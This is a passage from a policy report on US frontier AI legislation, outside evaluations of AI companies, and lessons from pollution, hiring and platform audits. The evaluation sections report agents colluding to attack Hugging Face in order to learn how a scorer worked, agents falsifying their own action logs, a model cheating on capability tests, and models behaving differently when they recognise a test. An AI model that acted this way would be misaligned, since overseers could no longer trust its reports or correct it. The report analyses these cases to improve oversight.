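That is a serious weakness, because a Secretary could use a provisional order to impose a suspension like Anthropic's in June 2026 and then let the order lapse, and in most cases no judge would rule on whether it was justified. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts. Anthropic's draft of October 2026 would require a judge's approval before any suspension.

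But the bill would also restrain the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI's commentary had criticized federal action that relied on "potentially legally questionable authorities" and gave the affected company no due process. An administration could still try to act on other grounds, such as export controls, but it would have to explain why those were its real grounds.

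"Imminent" may also be easier to satisfy than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. The Secretary might therefore stop the biology model before anyone had tried to build a weapon with it. The company would answer that, on this reading, the word "imminent" adds nothing.

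### How an IVO loses its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence on finding any of several faults, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, or obsolete methods.

An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards. To keep the licence, it must show that it identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to put bad news in writing, which letting companies choose their auditors tends to discourage. It could also encourage IVOs to list every weakness they can imagine, making the important ones hard for officials to find. If there were only three IVOs, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence.

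A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. So an IVO would not be liable for such harm if it was only careless, or if the harm was only property damage. The section would also forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but it sets no fine.

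Some protection makes sense, since one lawsuit over a pandemic would bankrupt any auditor and few insurers would cover it. But the bill could have capped damages instead of almost abolishing them. As written, it relies almost entirely on the Under Secretary to discipline IVOs.

### The dispute over state laws

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Its opponents included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan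 AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The clause also stops states from enforcing such obligations, so it could block existing laws despite the word "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

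The FRONTIER Act would require more of the biggest developers than any state law does. No state requires an adequacy review or can suspend a model. This is a better argument for a single standard than the usual one, which Representative Erin Houchin (R-Indiana), a sponsor of the bill, made in June when she warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. So far there are only three state laws in this field, all similar, and large companies can manage them. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, an advocacy group, called the Act "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" but conceded that it was not perfect.

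The clause's lack of a delayed start is hard to defend, however. States would lose their powers on the day the bill became law, but the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. During that year, large developers would have no legal duty to maintain a safety framework unless another law, such as the EU's, required one.

The clause also protects any company that builds an AI model, however small, whereas the federal duties apply only above the computing threshold. If an efficient new model needed half that much computing power but was just as dangerous, Congress would have imposed no duties on its developer, and states could not add any.

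Brad Carson, ARI's president, raised the wider objection in MeriTalk's report on the June draft. He argued that states have acted for two decades while Congress stalled, and that "tying their hands would be a generational mistake". As of 2026, three states have frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none, which supports his argument.

### Trahan's reworking

After Democrats won the House in November, Trahan began changing the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

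Trahan described the aim as a "federal floor" in a summary she published on 19 November, but no bill text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A floor would let Illinois keep its audit if it were stricter than the federal one. It is mostly not stricter than the audit in the July text, which would give federal auditors better access and subject companies to daily fines. A floor would matter more for future state laws. For example, California could decide in 2028 to make auditors test every model with its filters off, without needing Congress to agree.

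The audits of self-improvement would address an omission in the July text. IVOs already have to consider catastrophic risks from internal use, but the text doesn't require a company to disclose how much of the work on its next model it has handed to AI. A company could move from human to AI researchers over a year and would have to report the change only if an assessment identified a catastrophic risk in it.

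Trahan's fellow Democrat Ted Lieu of California, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a floor. In June, he and his fellow leaders of a Democratic commission on AI dismissed the Great American AI Act as unfit to be "the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu also has a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of an AI system. That bill covers only systems a company offers to others, so unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would not cover models used only internally.

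*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the safeguards that voters backed in the midterms. Their majority is large enough to pass a federal floor in the House without Obernolte. In the Senate they will need at least four Republicans, and then either Trump's signature or many more Republicans to override a veto. Trump wants a single federal standard in place of state rules. Trahan would give up most of the preemption in the July bill, which is what Republicans most wanted from it.

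## What outside examiners have been able to verify at AI companies

An auditor licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate for the risks its models pose. Outside examiners have worked with AI companies for several years without such a law, mostly by invitation, and their findings have been narrower. They have caught a company miscounting a survey, and they have reconstructed how hundreds of AI agents came to attack another firm. They find it much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and their tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release.

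### Four kinds of claim

Suppose the developer in the biology example makes four statements about its model:

- Two biologists graded every answer before release.
- The model refused 19 of 20 dangerous requests.
- Even without its filters, the model can't give serious help with a biological weapon.
- Once the public is using it, the model will not help anyone build one.

The statement about the biologists concerns a procedure, so questioning the model would not help to verify it. An auditor would look for the biologists' grading sheets and compare the dates on them with the release date. The auditor would also need to interview the biologists, because someone could have filled in the sheets afterwards.

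An auditor can try to reproduce the score of 19 out of 20 by rerunning the test with the same questions, settings and version of the model, which should also be the version on sale. "Black-box" access, which means sending requests and reading the answers, is enough for this. But only the company's records would show whether it had run the test five times and published the best score.

To check that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor has to try hard to bring it out, with the filters off and with people who know both biology and how to draw answers out of a model. The auditor may also need to train the model further, since anyone who stole the weights could do the same. "White-box" access lets auditors inspect the weights and the model's internal calculations, while "grey-box" access lets them inspect only part of this.

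The promise about the public is a forecast. An auditor would want to know how the company trained the model, what its monitoring has caught so far, and who will use the model for what. This information would improve the forecast, but people will still use the model in ways nobody tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it was very difficult to ensure that results meant much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

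| Kind of claim | Main evidence | Access | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure was followed | Records, logs and staff interviews | Internal documents and people | Steps nobody recorded, or records someone altered |
| A reported test result can be reproduced | A rerun of the test, and the original logs | Queries to the same version of the model, and test records | Runs the company did not report |
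| A dangerous ability is absent | Determined attempts to bring it out | The model without filters, and sometimes its weights | Abilities that better testers would have found |
| The model will behave safely after release | All of the above, plus details of training and monitoring of real use | Continuing access to systems and staff | Situations nobody foresaw |

Deeper access also creates more places where secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR, the research group whose employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Secure hardware may eventually help. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used it to protect both the company's model and the testers' methods, though only on small systems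 not in commercial use.

### A missing filter and a miscounted survey

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats between contractors and the company's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider testing the public product during those eleven months could have found the filters working there without learning that they were off for the contractor chats.

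Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in a risk report in August 2026. An auditor might have found it sooner by asking for a list of every place the company used its models and proof that the filters were on in each. This kind of check is tedious but doesn't require much knowledge of biology, and a compliance audit like Illinois's could do it well.

An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, shows what an outsider can find by checking the evidence behind a claim. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It focused on AI research, where a model that replaced human researchers could speed up the development of still more capable models. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.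 The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and those who put it at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box. Employees also knew the company would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

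Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem in its original review, published on 8 May. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

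METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but did not think the company's evidence established this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected that a model could greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

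METR saw an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the survey questions, but only summaries of the company's conversations with the five employees. For its previous review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

The review of the research claims began on 6 March and took two months. By the time it appeared, the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months. The review also did not apply to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and although it did not use that right or redact anything, readers could not know how many unfavourable reviews would appear under such terms.

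### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

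These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

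OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit. It first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts selected that way. After they pointed out the gaps this left, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their report after each visit.

They also checked whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor could check almost any set of records that a company hands over in a similar way, for example by choosing meetings from a calendar and asking for the minutes.

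The investigation had serious limits, most of which METR disclosed. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not question it or find out whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, but these did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, or whether its planned fixes would work. A regulator would most want to know about the fixes. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

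The three investigators also couldn't read that much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no sign that their AI agents had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

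The records were not fully reliable either. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the log of its own actions. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But auditors normally trust an automatic log more than an employee's memory, and doing so is less safe when the system under investigation can write to the log.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement when drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

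### One model, measured at 11 hours or 270

METR (2026) published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before the attack. OpenAI gave METR black-box access to the finished model and to a version without safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tries to measure how long a task a model can handle. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

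GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. For instance, it exploited faults in the test to find hidden information about the expected answers. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
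| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Every way of scoring an attempt in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for evaluating a capable model.

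METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its best competitors and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to rely partly on the company's numbers for a question that OpenAI's own safety framework treats as critical.

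OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published account. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

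Even a test with no cheating can't show that something never happens. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time someone asks, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

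Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean runs, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails no more than about 1 per cent of the time. At a 1 per cent failure rate, a million such requests to the finished product would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean runs. In the biology example, even a model that refused all 20 requests could have a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

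Independence is hard to achieve, because three hundred rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a few separate trials. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, but attackers look for unusual requests that work. The British and American government testers who examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters needed only one universal jailbreak to show that a filter could fail. If they had found none, they would have shown only that they could not break it in the time they had.

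The claim that a model lacks an ability is only as reliable as the best attempt to find it, so more runs do not make up for unskilled testers. Three hundred clumsy attempts to get help with a weapon show how often clumsy attempts succeed, but not whether a skilled tester could get that help.

### When a model recognises the test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 30 of 300 clean runs provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the model recognises every test, clean runs provide no bound, however many there are.

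METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. METR did not publish how often this happened, so nobody can use its assessment to correct a bound in the way just described. If an auditor reports 300 clean runs without estimating how often the model recognised the test, that figure may be far too reassuring.

The Hugging Face investigation measured a related behaviour. Agents read a published paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents researched extensively how to make their records look legitimate, which led to the falsified entries in 7 per cent of transcripts. This shows that models can change their conduct to suit what they expect an examiner to look at. It does not measure how often models recognise a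 disguised test, because these agents knew from the start that they were in one.

Auditors therefore have good reason to keep some of their methods secret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run tests where the company can't watch, so that it can't prepare the model for the questions. Records of ordinary use may also help, because a model then has less reason to suspect it is being tested.

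METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in its internal use of the model, which suggested that the company would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its behaviour. METR considers it impossible to tell a better-behaved model from a more secretive one with ordinary tests before release. An auditor would need to see how the company had trained the model, and in particular whether it had penalised suspicious reasoning and so taught the model to conceal it.

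### Four levels of assurance

The phrase "independently audited" could mean a three-week test or several years of supervision. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
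| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
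| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could confirm, for example, that they reproduced the company's tests and that the company followed its release procedure.

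Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought it feasible by mid-2026.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 closely. Its investigation at OpenAI used internal records and conversations with staff, as in AAL-2, but lasted six days and concerned one incident. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Both the investigation and the pilot were shorter than the months that AAL-2 requires. By mid-2026, examiners had used most of AAL-2's methods somewhere, but none of these examinations combined them in a full audit of one company.

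An Illinois auditor will have the legal right to see the documents that AAL-2 calls for, but the act does not specify which level the audit must meet. The company and its auditor could agree on an audit closer to AAL-1, which might cost half as much.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared the idea to the examiners regulators place inside large banks but admitted the parallel was imperfect. The most obvious difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

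The company first named Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had objected to such ties in an open letter.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is the most substantial so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague, and that METR employees on other projects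 can't see the six's work.

Anthropic can no longer veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the contents. These terms, reached after hard negotiation, are a clear improvement on those from the spring, under which the company could have stopped METR's review altogether. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

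Other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, in the lowest. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the August risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons, the same subject as the filter gap Anthropic had to disclose. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

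METR published reviews of two other parts of the August report, one on misaligned behaviour on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. The first came five days after Anthropic announced the arrangement, so METR probably began much of the work earlier. In October, METR also published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. The test uncovered several new vulnerabilities, as David Rein's earlier test at Anthropic had.

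OpenAI took longer to bring evaluators in. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. If that is true, evaluators will struggle to find out whether the company follows its procedures, because much of the evidence comes from staff.

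On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor training. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

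- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Records of training and internal use can provide direct evidence of whether models received such rewards or made such attempts. Apollo will find the claim about demanding tests harder to establish, because a clean result gives only an upper bound and a subversive model would have good reason to behave well in a test.

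Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said a manager had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself. Apollo could at least report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

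The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because an employee who notices something odd can look into it the same afternoon, while these evaluators receive what OpenAI agrees each assessment needs. OpenAI described the programme as a first phase and linked it to the White House accord, which promised less than Altman had. If Apollo's four months began when it signed, its work at OpenAI will end in mid-March 2027.

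## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from older audit mandates

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators they let in, and developers also choose their own auditors under both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act. Factories, employers, social media platforms and listed companies have had audit duties for longer, and they usually hire their own auditors. The best evidence of how hiring one's own auditor affects audit results comes from a randomised trial among polluting factories in Gujarat, India.

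### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send a yearly audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases.

Gujarat's written rules for auditors were stricter than Illinois's will be. The board recertified each audit team every two years and could decertify a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

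Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test another arrangement at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They left about half the plants, chosen at random, under the usual system. At the others, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
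- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. About 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put the plant within the legal limit. For airborne particulates, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' readings clustered between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which suggests that they invented figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

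| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

The new arrangement made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less likely across all pollutants, though the table shows that some auditors still misreported figures. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

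Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It often threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but rarely did so to plants just over the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the owners expected someone to act on them. The same problem could arise under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could perhaps publish a report that its safeguards are inadequate and carry on as before.

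The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new arrangement became eligible at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, one known for leniency will win more work despite the back-checks, and an auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing more work.

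In a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the auditor and set the fee, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Illinois already makes developers share the cost of administering its act, so it could collect audit fees in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a second assessment, but it doesn't require any at random.

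Back-checks suit pollution audits because two honest teams with the same instruments should get similar readings. In the biology example, a second team could rerun the 20 dangerous questions or look for the biologists' grading sheets, but it would have a harder time checking an auditor's opinion that the test was too easy. Two good biologists might disagree about that, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward auditors for guessing its opinion. The Gujarat scheme therefore fits compliance audits much better than adequacy audits.

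### New York City's missing audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports at 18 employers and notices at 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

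These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply only to tools that heavily influence the decision. A company whose managers read every application could conclude that its software is exempt, even if the managers nearly always follow the software's ranking. If an employer has published nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool, considers itself exempt or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

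The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. In nearly all of them, the tool selected people from each group at 80 per cent or more of the rate for the most favoured group, a threshold used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also stop using the tool, or decide that the law had never applied to it, and publish nothing.

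The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints can't make up for this, because applicants seldom know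 that software rejected them.

The frontier AI laws make it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than how much a piece of software influences a manager, and from 2027 large developers must register with Illinois. However, a company could still decide which models and internal uses to show the auditor. If Anthropic had given an auditor a list of "relevant" systems, the auditor might never have looked at the contractor chats that ran without filters. A law that gives auditors access should also let them check that such a list is complete.

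### Platforms that supply their own criteria

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The first 19 published their audits in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

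The auditors had to apply a law with many undefined terms, such as "promptly" and "frequently". Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's report on Facebook used the text of the law as its audit criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For example, under Facebook's definition, users post illegal content "frequently" once they have done so seven times in a year. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

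An Illinois auditor will likewise check a company against a framework that the company wrote. Even under the DSA, which tells auditors to assess compliance with the law itself, most auditors relied on the platforms' interpretations. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act, even though it requires an adequacy review. An IVO wanting to avoid a dispute could accept the developer's estimate of a model's benefits and risks, then confirm that the paperwork supported it. The Commerce Department would need to publish its own examples of inadequate safeguards to make this harder.

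Auditors also declined to judge the most important part of the platforms, the algorithms that choose what people see. EY gave no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" in its report on YouTube, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace part of the problem to the auditors' use of techniques from financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. A recommendation algorithm responds to each user and can behave differently an hour later. The platform's own explanation of its recommendations may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos it showed these accounts by saying that the user had commented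 on similar ones. The researchers want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. AI evaluators already work in much this way, so an accounting firm that took on AI audits would need to hire some of them or work with them.

### The auditor that X replaced

When the European Commission was already investigating a platform's compliance with a duty, most auditors withheld their opinion on that duty. EY did so for 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, arguing that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

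FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave its opinions anyway, and several were negative. For instance, it reported that X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired another auditor, BDO, for the following year. BDO followed the industry's practice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. The DSA allows such a change, and X may have had other reasons for it. But of the 19 platforms and search engines, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and the other 17 had less critical auditors.

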